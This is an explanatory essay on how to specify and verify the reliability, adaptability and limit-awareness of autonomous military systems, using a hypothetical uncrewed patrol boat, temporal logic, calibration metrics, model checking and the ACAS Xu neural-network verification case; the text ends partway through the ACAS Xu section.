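# Specifying and verifying the trustworthiness of autonomous military systems

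## What trust, trustworthiness, specification and verification mean

An autonomous system is a machine whose software chooses its own actions toward a goal for some period without a person controlling it. Armed forces already use partly autonomous aircraft, boats and ground vehicles for reconnaissance, supply and strikes, and they want machines that need less supervision. One reason is that a strike by a single small drone in the war in Ukraine can occupy three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Another is that most drones depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and an enemy who jams the link usually brings the drone down or sends it off course.

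Handing decisions to software makes sense only if the software is trustworthy. To find out whether it is, someone has to state exactly what the machine must do and then check that it does so.

In a hypothetical example, a navy sends out an uncrewed patrol boat for 48 hours. The boat must search an area of coastal water, stay inside a boundary, classify the vessels it meets as fishing boats, merchant ships or warships, and call a human operator ashore when it is unsure of a classification. It carries cameras, a radar, satellite navigation and a radio, but no weapon.

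### Automation, autonomy and artificial intelligence

Automation is a fixed response to a set condition, like a bilge pump that starts when water lifts a float. With autonomy, someone gives the machine a task and the software works out how to do it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of techniques. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and AI as one means of getting the task done. Machine learning is a branch of AI in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An autonomous system can work without machine learning, and plenty of AI programs, such as one that sorts photographs for an analyst, don't control a machine.

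Autonomy also comes in degrees, and a machine's degree of autonomy can change during a single trip. The guidebook describes a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads but pulls over at a construction site and signals a control room, where a person steers it past the obstruction. The patrol boat's call to its operator is a similar arrangement.

The official US definition of an autonomous weapon system comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026) and revised in 2023. Once someone has switched it on, such a system can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. The patrol boat is therefore an autonomous system but not an autonomous weapon system. If the navy mounted a gun on it and an operator selected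 each target, it would be a semi-autonomous weapon system. If the software selected the targets, the same boat would be an autonomous weapon system. Bondar and Mande stress that the test concerns the human role, not the hardware, and they want the Pentagon to apply it also to command software that assigns targets to other machines. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days.

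*Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (Krause, 2021) reports that the UK Ministry of Defence calls a system autonomous only if it is "capable of understanding high-level intent and direction". Few if any current machines would meet this definition, since it is unclear what understanding would mean in software or how anyone would test for it. The American definition, by contrast, describes something an observer can see.

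People still use terms for autonomy loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, says that people routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. Even specialists are inconsistent. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, but some pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. They are more reliable about narrower functions such as automatic target recognition and navigation aids, which are routine in Ukraine.

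### The layers of control software

Control software turns sensor readings into actions, and engineers usually divide it into layers. On the patrol boat, perception first turns camera images, radar echoes and position fixes into a picture of the surroundings, which might show a vessel two kilometres ahead, probably a trawler, moving north. Planning uses that picture and the mission orders to choose what to do next, for instance to break off the search pattern, pass behind the trawler and take a closer look. Low-level control carries out the choice by adjusting rudder and throttle many times a second to hold the planned course against wind and current.

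Engineers now usually build the perception layer with machine learning, because nobody can write rules that tell a trawler from a patrol craft pixel by pixel. Planning more often uses hand-written rules and search algorithms, and low-level control more often uses the mathematics of feedback, as autopilots have for decades. The guidebook's ground vehicle follows this pattern, with learned computer vision and a route planner that might well be rule-based. The pattern is only a convention, though, and researchers have also trained neural networks (the layered mathematical functions behind most current machine learning) for planning and control.

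The division matters because engineers can inspect a rule, but they have no comparable way to inspect a pattern that a network has learned from its training images. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vision component that appears to recognise stop signs but actually reacts to a certain shade of red, whatever the shape. It would do well in many tests but would also classify an awning of that shade as a stop sign.

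Military writers often describe the same machinery as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Observing and orienting correspond roughly to perception, deciding to planning, and acting to low-level control and the moving parts. In the guidebook's undersea-vehicle example, observing and acting touch the physical world, while orienting and deciding happen entirely inside the computer. Testers can therefore test those two steps in simulation, cheaply and often. But noise, delay or miscalibration in one component can grow as it passes through the others, so a system can fail even though every component passed its own test. For example, a radar that reports positions half a second late may be acceptable on its own but can cause a failure if a planner treats those positions as current.

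### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, whether or not that reliance is justified. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that justify it. The Pentagon's guidebook makes the same distinction. It describes trust as "a personal, human feature" that varies with education, experience and temperament, and trustworthiness as a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively.

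People can trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. A smooth demonstration or a well-designed screen may raise a crew's trust without making the boat any more trustworthy. One widely reported accident may destroy trust in a machine that is still better than the alternative. Krause describes how people may over-trust a machine that has wide freedom and little competence, or restrict a capable machine so tightly that they lose most of its value. A survey showing that sailors have confidence in the boat is therefore evidence of their trust, and somebody still has to examine the boat to learn whether it is trustworthy.

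The Department of Defense's list of properties to look for sensibly starts with effective performance, since a boat that never leaves harbour can be safe without doing its job. Next come safety, security, reliability, availability (readiness when needed), maintainability (ease of repair and updating) and people's ability to understand the system. Because there is no crew, the last two entries require that the system be able to report problems it cannot handle and that people be able to take control when one of the other properties fails.

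A boat that called its operator about every vessel would meet the reporting requirement, since it would leave no problem unreported, but it would be useless because the operator might as well watch the cameras. A boat that never called would save the operator's time but let all its mistakes through. A useful boat calls mostly when it would otherwise have been wrong, and it is much harder to build and check than either extreme.

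Researchers outside the military define trustworthiness differently. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur et al., 2022) calls an autonomous system trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and limit harmful ones. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama et al., 2023) reviews the literature and sorts the qualities it found into eight categories, ranging from functionality and reliability to ethics. People ultimately care about outcomes, but these depend on orders and luck as well as on the machine, and they occur only after someone has used it. Testers can check a list of properties beforehand, which makes it more practical.

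### Specification, verification, validation and certification

A specification states what a system must do or avoid, precisely enough to check. For an autonomous boat, "stay inside the boundary" becomes a specification once it includes the coordinates, an allowance for navigation error and a rule for whether the bow drifting over the line for two seconds counts as a crossing. Any sailor could follow the instruction "behave considerately toward fishing crews", but it would have to be made more precise before anyone could test a boat against it.

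Much of what governs human conduct is of this second kind. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the UK Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left-hand lane "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Learner drivers pick up the meaning from instructors and practice, but a programmer has to specify a distance for every combination of speeds, road surfaces and neighbouring cars, and assume something about what the other drivers will do. If that assumption is wrong, the whole design may be unsafe.

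Overly detailed specifications also fail. The guidebook gives the example of systems engineers who want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. The literal requirement "the arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool". The engineers can list the objects to avoid, but that allows the arm to hit anything not on the list. If they instead delete the behaviour as untestable, the designer has to guess what the arm should do.

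Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. Chance and colleagues point out that the specification has to come first, because otherwise there is nothing to check against. Validation checks whether the specification captures what users need in real conditions, and the guidebook's glossary calls for it to be done in "the most realistic environment achievable". Suppose the navy draws the patrol boundary from an old chart and the true limit lies a kilometre further in. The boat stays within the boundary it was given, so it passes verification even though it enters a neighbour's waters. Further verification, even by mathematical proof, would not reveal the mistake.

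Certification is an authority's formal decision, based on stated evidence, that a system may be used for a stated purpose. The closest equivalent for American autonomous weapons is a pair of reviews by senior defence officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. A certificate records a judgement that the evidence was good enough, but adds no new evidence.

### What changes without an operator

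The specification of a crewed patrol craft covers the hull, the engines and the radar. It omits instructions to steer round a swimmer or to distrust a position fix that puts the boat on a hillside, because people can infer them. The Department of Defense observes that its operating concepts have traditionally left many assumptions unstated for this reason, and that developers of autonomous systems now have to make them explicit. Developers cannot be sure of finding them all, because assumptions that everyone shares are easy to overlook.

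Operators also provide a final check on the information a system gives them. If the satellite position jumps ten miles, a helmsman looks out of the window. The guidebook calls this the operator's "sanity check" and counts the operator as an independent layer of safety. Removing the operator removes that layer, and much of the responsibility for safety then moves from the user to the people who design, build and test the machine. They must anticipate problems that a crew would have handled as they arose.

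Crews find new uses for equipment as well. Engineers designed the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb, for fixed targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out techniques for hitting moving vehicles with it. When no operator is continuously present, it will largely be up to testers to show that a system can adapt in this way.

Human control is also fallible. Even with highly trained operators, the Department of Defense loses several lives and millions of dollars' worth of equipment every year in accidents with its own systems. A fair comparison is therefore between autonomous systems and real crews, including tired ones.

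### Why war is harder

A military machine may have to work almost anywhere, though civil machines face difficult conditions too, and a city street is busier than most stretches of sea. The guidebook lists weather, terrain, background clutter, friendly forces, bystanders and threats among the things that vary, and estimates that together they could easily give billions to trillions of combinations. At one trial a minute, a billion trials would take about 1,900 years. Testers can therefore try only a sample of the combinations, and the results predict performance in service only if the sample resembles the conditions the machine will meet.

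In war, nobody can be confident of that. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires weapons to have shown their performance and reliability "under realistic conditions", according to the Department of Defense's announcement. But there are no data on how an adversary will behave in a future conflict, and likely adversaries hide their plans and tactics and plant misleading signs. Simulators help, but they often miss the complexity of real combat.

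A storm can be worse than the designers expected, but an opponent deliberately looks for ways to make the system fail. An enemy can jam or falsify the data that a machine receives, and small, well-chosen changes to an input can make a learned component misread it. Test results are therefore a weaker guide to how the system will perform against an opponent. Suppose the patrol boat misclassifies one vessel in a thousand during trials among ordinary traffic. That rate gives little indication of how the boat will classify the vessel of a smuggler who has found out which vessels it gets wrong and repainted his own to match.

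### Reliability, adaptability and awareness of limits

Three of the properties that would justify relying on such a machine are especially hard to define. One is reliability, which means doing the job without failure for its full duration under the promised conditions. For the boat, that means searching for 48 hours without breaking down, crossing a boundary or missing a stretch of water.

Adaptability means maintaining or recovering acceptable performance when conditions differ from what the designers expected, such as a week of fog, a damaged camera, or a type of vessel that was not in the training images. Some researchers treat it as part of reliability. The argument for separating the two is that a boat can have an excellent record in the waters it was built for and perform badly elsewhere. Adaptability can also weaken the evidence for reliability, because software that keeps learning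 at sea is no longer the version that was tested.

Awareness of limits means that the system can detect when its judgement is likely to be wrong, and acts on that. It does not imply consciousness. Classification software commonly gives each answer a confidence score, such as 90 per cent for "trawler", and engineers can check whether answers with that score are right about nine times in ten. They can also check what the boat does when the score is low. Turning any of the three into a specification requires more than these checks, starting with a definition precise enough to express mathematically.

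There are several kinds of evidence, and none can replace another. Conceptual analysis can establish whether a requirement makes sense before anyone spends money on it. A mathematical proof covers every case within a model of the machine. Statistical testing estimates how often the actual machine fails in the conditions sampled. Laboratory experiments measure how well software detects unfamiliar inputs, and flight trials add real weather and hardware, with simpler software ready to override the controller. Philosophers and psychologists have studied how far trust between people is a guide to trust in machines. Fielded weapons provide further evidence, much of it from accidents. Certifying bodies have rules about which evidence to accept and how a developer must argue from it to a claim of safety.

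## Writing reliability, adaptability and awareness of limits as specifications

Before anyone can prove or test that the patrol boat is reliable, adaptable and aware of its limits, someone has to write down what those words require of it. Each has at least one short, exact mathematical definition. These definitions assume that someone has already decided what counts as a failure, which conditions the claim covers, and which changes the boat has to cope with, and most of the difficulty is in making those decisions.

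### Reliability

Engineers write reliability as a function of time. R(t) is the probability that a system runs from the start of its task until time t without a failure. The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, λ, so that the chance of failing in the next minute is the same however long the system has already been running. Multiplying the chances of surviving one short interval after another then gives

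R(t) = exp(−λt)

If the boat fails on average once in 1,000 hours, its failure rate λ is 0.001 per hour, and its chance of completing a 48-hour patrol is exp(−0.048), or about 95.3 per cent. A navy that wanted 99 per cent would need a boat that fails about once in 4,800 hours. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, puts the usual requirement for safety-critical systems at about one failure in 100 million hours, and writes that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee it.

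A constant failure rate suits parts that break at random, such as electronics in the middle of their working life. Software instead fails when it receives an input it handles wrongly, so its failure rate depends on its surroundings as much as on the code. Suppose the boat fails once in 1,000 hours in clear weather but once in 20 hours in fog. Its chance of completing a patrol is 95 per cent in clear weather and 9 per cent in fog. If one patrol in ten is foggy, the average is about 87 per cent. With the same software, the average falls to about 52 per cent in a season when half the patrols are foggy.

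Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They applied this to 479 "disengagements" that four self-driving car companies reported from public roads in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Their model predicted each company's monthly count from the miles driven and a rate that could drift steadily over time. If the events were independent, a measure of the scatter around those predictions should have been near 1. It was 1.09 for Cruise and 1.12 for Zoox, but 2.03 for Waymo and 2.99 for Pony AI. At Waymo and Pony AI, either the events clustered or the rate varied with something the model left out, so a single rate λ would have described them poorly.

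A disengagement is an exit from self-driving mode, not a crash, so a car that hands over to its driver whenever it is unsure adds to the count. Yet Pan and colleagues also argue that an AI system has behaved reliably if it notices a gap in its own reasoning and passes the case to a person. Both conventions are defensible, but the same handover is a failure under the first and reliable behavior under the second. For the patrol boat, this choice matters more than any other. If the boat calls its operator 200 times on a patrol, its reliability over 48 hours is practically zero if every call counts as a failure, but may be excellent if none does.

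Failures also differ in how much harm they do, so a sensible specification sets a separate limit for each kind: breaking down, crossing the boundary, taking a warship for a trawler. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score for this reason. An agent that behaved safely 99 per cent of the time and did catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 per cent would otherwise get a good average. (Their agents are programs built on language models that carry out tasks with software tools.)

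Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency, which a failure rate misses. They run each task several times, take the share p of successful runs, and score consistency as (2p − 1)². Suppose two boats each classify 80 per cent of vessels correctly. One always gets the same kinds of vessel right and the same kinds wrong, and scores 1. The other has an 80 per cent chance of classifying any vessel correctly, and scores 0.36. A crew could plan around the first boat's weaknesses, but a smuggler could exploit them. A boat that failed every time would also score 1, so consistency can only supplement R(t). Across 15 models and two sets of test tasks, the researchers found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose markedly. Those tasks were digital, so the result provides little evidence about boats, but it shows that a developer can improve average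 performance without improving reliability much.

### Adaptability

No standard for adaptability exists yet, as Chance and colleagues point out, and engineers have several definitions to choose from.

One specification sets a minimum for worst-case performance. The navy draws up a list E of conditions, such as fog, night, heavy rain and the loss of one camera, and requires the boat to classify at least, say, 85 per cent of vessels correctly in each. Rabanser and colleagues use a relative measure: accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. This ratio can rank a weak system above a better one. A boat that scores 50 per cent in all weathers gets a perfect 1, while a boat that drops from 95 to 85 per cent gets 0.89, despite being more accurate throughout. A navy would therefore want an absolute minimum as well. Their list of changes covers tool faults,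 rearranged data and reworded instructions, but deliberately leaves out hostile attacks, which a military list would have to include.

*Temporal Logic Resilience for Dynamical Systems* (2024) fixes the required behaviour and defines resilience as the largest disturbance, within a given set, under which the system still behaves as required. For example, if the boat's resilience to currents is 2 metres per second, it stays inside its boundary in any current up to that speed. This number is useful because it has a physical meaning, but it does not measure resilience to other problems, such as a damaged camera.

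Even under a worst-case definition, testers have to try the boat in every condition on the list, because they can't tell in advance which one is worst for the software. Many machines that work in the hardest conditions also manage the easier ones, but Sifakis reports that AI driving systems in simulation don't reliably behave that way. A system can get through a difficult intersection and then fail in a simpler version of it with fewer vehicles.

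A different approach is to allow lapses but require quick recovery. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with lane keeping. Requiring a car to always stay in its lane is too strict, because a neighbouring vehicle may force it out. The car should instead have to return promptly and then stay in the lane.

They write this in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a measured quantity changes over time. For the boat, the quantity could be its distance from the planned search track, and the condition, φ, that this distance is at most 50 metres. The symbol ¬ means "not". G stands for "always", so G[0,60] φ means that φ holds at every moment of the next 60 minutes. F stands for "eventually" and needs φ to hold at some moment in the interval. U stands for "until": in A U[0,10] B, A keeps holding until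 B takes over, and B has to take over within 10 minutes. The requirement is then

¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

In words, the boat is off its track for no longer than α, and then stays on it for at least β. If α is 10 minutes and β is 2 hours, a wave may knock the boat off course, but the boat has to return within 10 minutes and then stay on course for at least 2 hours.

Simpler formulas don't capture this. "Always φ" is false if there is any lapse. "Eventually φ" is true of a boat that crosses its track for a second and drifts off again. "Eventually, within α, always φ for β" comes closer, but it would also be true of a boat that returned after 3 minutes, wandered off after 5 and came back for good after 8. Chen and colleagues' formula is false for that boat, because it requires the first recovery to last for β.

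They also measure the margin as a pair of numbers: how early the recovery came and how much longer than required it lasted. A boat that returns after 4 minutes and holds its track for 150 scores (6, 30), because it recovered 6 minutes early and held its track 30 minutes longer than required. They computed such pairs for package-delivery drones and for flocks of moving agents. The logic does not always rank one pair above another. A system that scores (2, 5) recovers later than one that scores (3, 3) but holds for longer, so someone has to decide whether the speed of recovery or how long it lasts matters more for the mission.

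Another measure compares the boat with one built for the new conditions. If P(e) is the boat's performance in conditions e, and P*(e) is that of a boat designed for e, the loss is P*(e) − P(e). This is fair to the developer, since fog makes vessels hard for any boat to recognise. A boat that classifies 70 per cent of vessels correctly in fog has adapted well if a boat built for fog manages 72. But the comparison requires a second boat, or a good estimate of how one would perform, for every set of conditions. A small loss can also still be dangerous, because 70 per cent may be too low for any patrol.

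All of these definitions depend on a list of the changes that count. The list is part of the formula in the worst-case definition and in the comparison with a purpose-built boat. The recovery formula doesn't include disturbances, so the need for a list is easy to miss. That formula applies to a single voyage, and a claim about the boat in general needs a list of the disturbances it covers, because no boat recovers from every possible one.

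The changes that matter most in war may be the ones nobody listed. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite, built for a low-intensity conflict and then needed in a war where the enemy jams the signal. Another of its examples is a ground vehicle designed for marked American roads that has to drive on the left in Britain, or on roads with no markings. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping part of the list secret so that the developer can't prepare for each item, but the secret items would still be limited to changes somebody had thought of.

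### Awareness of limits

Of the three properties, awareness of limits has the most developed vocabulary. A classifier is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a share p of the answers it gives with that confidence is correct. In practice, testers group the answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself instead of referring to a person. Selective risk is the error rate among the cases it decides.

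Suppose the boat meets 1,000 vessels on a patrol in the waters where its developers collected their training images. If it decided every case itself, it would get 80 wrong. It refers the 200 cases in which it is least certain, and these include 60 of the 80 errors. That leaves 20 errors among 800 decisions, a selective risk of 2.5 per cent. If it had picked the 200 at random, it would have caught about 16 errors and the risk would have stayed at about 8 per cent, so the confidence scores do help to identify errors.

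The navy then sends the same boat to another coast, where the fishing fleet looks different. The boat would now get 150 vessels wrong, and only 40 of those are among the 200 it refers.

| | Home waters | New waters |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels met | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors if the boat decided every case | 80 | 150 |
| Cases referred to the operator | 200 | 200 |
| Errors among the referred cases | 60 | 40 |
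| Errors among the 800 decided cases | 20 | 110 |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 2.5% | 13.75% |

The underlying error rate has nearly doubled, but the selective risk is five and a half times as high, because the boat has become worse at both classifying vessels and detecting its own errors. The operator ashore still gets 200 calls, so the number of calls doesn't indicate a problem.

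Calibration alone would not make the boat useful. Suppose its software reports 92 per cent confidence for every vessel. In home waters 920 of its 1,000 answers are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence is the same for errors and correct answers, so the boat cannot use it to select the least certain cases to refer. In the new waters only 85 per cent of its answers are right, so it is no longer calibrated either.

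The missing quality is discrimination, which testers measure by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right one has the higher confidence. For the boat that always reports 92 per cent, every pair is a tie. The opposite fault also occurs. A classifier that gives 60 per cent to all its right answers and 50 per cent to all its wrong ones separates them perfectly but is badly calibrated. Pan and colleagues want both discrimination and calibration measured wherever a confidence threshold decides whether a system acts or asks for human input.

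A single score that combines the two can mislead. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). They subtract it from 1 so that higher is better. The boat that always reports 92 per cent would score about 0.93 in home waters because most of its answers are right. A high score can therefore reflect accuracy, which they set out to keep separate, and give little indication of whether a system can spot its own mistakes.

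A usable requirement might be that, in listed waters, the boat decides at least 80 per cent of cases itself and gets at most 3 per cent of those wrong. It needs both numbers because a boat could meet the first by referring no cases to the operator, and the second by referring all of them. It also has to specify a fallback, such as keeping 500 metres away from the vessel until someone replies, because the operator may take ten minutes to answer or an enemy may be jamming the radio.

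### Does reliability underlie the rest?

Reliability, adaptability and awareness of limits may not need three separate definitions. *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) treats reliability and accuracy as central. A sailor can trust a compass that keeps finding magnetic north as the boat pitches, but should stop trusting it if nearby iron nails pull the needle away. Devitt calls adaptability "a higher order reliability". A rescue dog that has never seen an avalanche is trustworthy if its handler can rely on it to cope with one. Redundancy also serves reliability, as with the Space Shuttle's set of four identical computers. Chance and colleagues summarise this as the view that all other properties stem from reliability and accuracy. Devitt's account is less sweeping, because it also includes integrity, meaning motives, honesty and character. Devitt suggests, though, that for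 machines these may matter mainly in the people who build them.

Adaptability requirements can be written as reliability requirements, which supports Devitt. Requiring R(48 hours) to be at least 95 per cent in every condition on a list sets a worst-case standard for adaptability, but it is also a reliability requirement with a long list of conditions. The recovery formula reduces to reliability in the same way if "failure" means taking more than ten minutes to return to the track. This doesn't make adaptability easier to check. A handler has grounds for relying on the dog because dogs have a long record of coping with the unfamiliar. The developer of a new boat has a short record at best, and each software update makes that record less valuable as evidence.

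Awareness of limits doesn't reduce to reliability so neatly. Two boats could each misclassify 80 vessels in 1,000, one giving the informative confidence scores and the other always reporting 92 per cent. They would be equally accurate, and equally reliable if a failure is a misclassification. Yet with an operator ashore to take 200 cases, the first boat's error rate would fall to 2.5 per cent while the second's would stay at about 8 per cent. Redefining failure as a wrong answer that the boat doesn't refer to the operator would save the theory by making the first boat more reliable, but only because the new definition includes awareness of limits. Similarly, a compass that reads five degrees off every day is reliable and inaccurate, and a navigator can correct for it, but neither reliability nor accuracy would make a compass warn of the nails.

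Devitt is more convincing on thresholds, which depend on what is at stake. A robot that drops one capsicum in ten may be good enough for a farm, but the same software would be unacceptable in a machine that lifts children out of a boat. The 3 per cent in the patrol boat's requirement likewise comes from the mission. If the navy later armed the boat, the same measured performance might be far from good enough.

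### Where the properties conflict

A boat that learns at sea may become more adaptable, but each change makes earlier test results less relevant. The Department of Defense describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible and useful in a forest, but it could stop the vehicle from crossing a ploughed field. Learning can also erase older skills. A boat that spent a summer among yachts might become much worse at recognising warships, because what it learned from common cases had overwritten what it had learned from rare ones.

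Pan and colleagues would treat every change that a system keeps as a new version, and have engineers record it and retest whatever it affects. The specification can stay the same because the boundary hasn't changed, but engineers need new evidence that the system meets it. If the boat updated itself every night and the retest took a week, the evidence would never be current. Freezing the software before departure avoids this, but limits the boat to adaptations that its developers built in and tested, such as switching to radar when a camera fails.

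This conflict affects armed forces more than most users. Redfield's slides from the US Naval Research Laboratory, *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, compare defence systems with industrial ones. Industrial systems work in surroundings that vary little, and nobody modifies them once they are running. Defence systems work in highly varied surroundings for hours to months, are modified from time to time, and can cause a catastrophe if they make a mistake. They therefore have a greater need to adapt, but they also need stronger evidence of trustworthiness, which adaptation weakens.

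Referral also takes up the operator's time. Two hundred calls in 48 hours is about one every 14 minutes, and at three minutes each they take ten hours. If the navy gave one operator five such boats, the calls would take 50 hours of a 48-hour patrol, which is more than the operator could give even without sleeping. The boats would have to wait for answers or act without them, and the 2.5 per cent figure would no longer apply.

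In the new waters the boat also cannot meet both halves of its requirement, deciding 80 per cent of cases and keeping errors to 3 per cent of them. It could refer more cases, or keep deciding as many and make more errors. The specification should state which limit to relax, because otherwise the programmer will make that choice, perhaps without noticing. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a similar choice for a self-driving car in a busy market square. Waiting until the way is completely clear is safest but may take all day, while creeping forward makes progress at some risk to the people around the car.

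### Requirements that nobody can check

Writing "the system shall know its limits" in a contract is easy, but checking that a system meets this requirement is much harder. Sifakis finds this gap throughout the official literature on trustworthy AI, where public and private bodies publish requirements for how AI systems should reason and behave, often without the methods needed to build or verify such systems.

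Some of the difficulty comes from poorly written specifications, such as the robot arm's contradictory orders. The Department of Defense attributes these to systems engineers who lack expertise in autonomy. Some specify so much detail that the designer has nothing left to decide, while others remove nearly every requirement as untestable.

Formal notation makes some specification errors easier to find. In temporal logic, the robot arm's orders become "always, the arm touches no object" and "eventually, the arm grasps the tool". If the tool counts as an object, the two orders contradict each other, and a program can detect the contradiction. It cannot detect that an object is missing from a list of objects to avoid, because the specification doesn't mention that object.

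It also exposes assumptions that people would never think to state. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a warehouse robot that was required never to hit a wall. A program that tried to build a controller to meet this requirement reported that none could exist, because the specification didn't rule out walls that move and strike the robot. The engineers fixed the problem by specifying that walls don't move.

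The Department of Defense's guidebook gives mostly sound advice on writing requirements. It advises engineers to state what the system must achieve but not how, name the decisions the machine will make, ask for the minimum capability the mission needs, look for contradictions and record the constraints they have assumed. It also recommends leaving requirements flexible enough to cope with undocumented failures, which is hard to combine with its call for measurable goals. Redfield asks where specifying a system ends and designing it begins, and leaves the question open. Redfield's slides also separate three questions about a robot: whether it can pick up a cup, which cup it picks up, and whether it should be picking up a cup at all, which is the only one of the three about whether the specification itself is right.

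Some requirements are hard to check because a person has to interpret the system's outputs. Sifakis distinguishes systems of this kind from those whose correctness is a mathematical relation between inputs and outputs. The patrol boat combines the two. Comparing coordinates shows whether it stayed inside its boundary. But whether it was right to call a vessel a fishing boat depends on what counts as one, and two officers may disagree about a trawler that carries a few nets and a naval radar. An error rate of 2.5 per cent can be measured only after somebody has settled such cases.

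Sifakis also argues that trustworthiness includes "cognitive" properties, which concern what a system knows and how it uses that knowledge. Observers cannot establish these properties from behaviour alone. For example, a system that says something false is lying only if it represents the statement as false, and an examiner has to look inside the system to find that out. Similarly, the boat would be truly aware of its limits only if it held a representation of its own abilities and consulted it. Current machine-learning systems generally don't hold such knowledge in a form that anyone can inspect. Sifakis proposes an architecture with an explicit store of knowledge, but presents its use in testing as a research direction rather than a proven solution.

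Coverage and selective risk avoid this difficulty because testers can calculate both from the boat's answers, with no theory of what it knows. That is a strong argument for using them if a navy wants something it can check now. Their weakness, as the second coast showed, is that they describe only the waters where testers measured them. Sifakis is right that good behaviour in a sample of situations is weak evidence about others. But an inspector who could read the boat's beliefs about itself would still have to find out whether they held true on a new coast.

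For uncrewed aircraft, Abeywickrama and colleagues focus on how to specify behaviour in situations beyond the limits of training. Their example is a drone that uses machine learning to practise bird-like perched landings in gusty wind, and may then meet wind unlike any it has practised in. They note that current aviation standards don't cover this kind of learned software. Their paper is a research agenda, and they deliberately leave the formal treatment for later.

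A specification can still set requirements for such situations. Some requirements don't refer to training. For example, the boat should stay inside its boundary whether or not it recognises the vessels around it, and engineers can state that once for all waters, provided that the boat can still determine its position. The navy cannot specify the correct classification of a type of vessel that nobody has imagined, but it can require the boat to treat an unfamiliar vessel as unknown, keep its distance and call. That requirement works only when the software recognises that a vessel is unfamiliar, and keeping its distance may be the wrong response if the vessel is sinking.

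## What mathematical proof has shown about control software

Unlike a trial, a proof about an autonomous patrol boat covers every situation in a mathematical model of the boat, including those nobody thought to test. Researchers have proved useful properties of small neural networks, of the code that keeps programs separate on a shared computer, and of rule-based programs that make high-level decisions. How useful each proof is depends on how well the model matches the machine.

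### Model checking and theorem proving

A model checker is a program that works through every state a system can reach. Suppose the boat's software has four modes (searching, approaching, waiting for the operator, keeping clear) and records whether the vessel ahead is identified, whether the operator has replied and whether the radio works. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 states. The specification forbids the boat to approach an unidentified vessel before the operator replies. The checker starts from the initial state, lists every state that could come next, then every state that could follow those, and stops when it finds no new ones. If it reaches a forbidden state, it prints the steps that led there. For example, the boat starts to approach, the software loses the identification and asks the operator, the radio fails, a timer runs out, and the software returns to its previous mode, approaching.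 A sea trial would reveal this fault only if the radio failed while the boat was waiting for a reply.

The number of states grows quickly with the number of variables. Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion combinations, and a position in metres adds many more. Engineers therefore simplify the model, for instance by replacing exact distances with "near" and "far". The proof then covers only the simplified system.

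Theorem proving avoids listing states. An engineer writes an argument, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. Suppose the boat travels at most 10 metres between one steering decision and the next, and its software never allows a move toward the boundary from less than 10 metres away. If the boat is inside the boundary at one decision, it is still inside at the next, so a boat that starts inside always stays inside. This argument covers infinitely many positions, but it depends on the 10-metre assumption. If a tide carried the boat 12 metres between decisions, the boat could cross the boundary even though the proof was valid.

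### The ACAS Xu networks

Neither method transfers easily to a neural network, whose inputs vary continuously and whose behaviour comes from thousands of learned numbers instead of readable rules. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises uncrewed aircraft when to turn. Its developers first used a table of the best advice for each combination of sensor measurements. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

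Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that these simulations cannot rule out a wrong answer somewhere between the simulated points. They set out to prove properties of the networks over whole ranges of inputs.

The system has seven inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, the two speeds v_own and v_int, the time τ until the two are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. There is a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ, so each network takes only the other five inputs. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and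 strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

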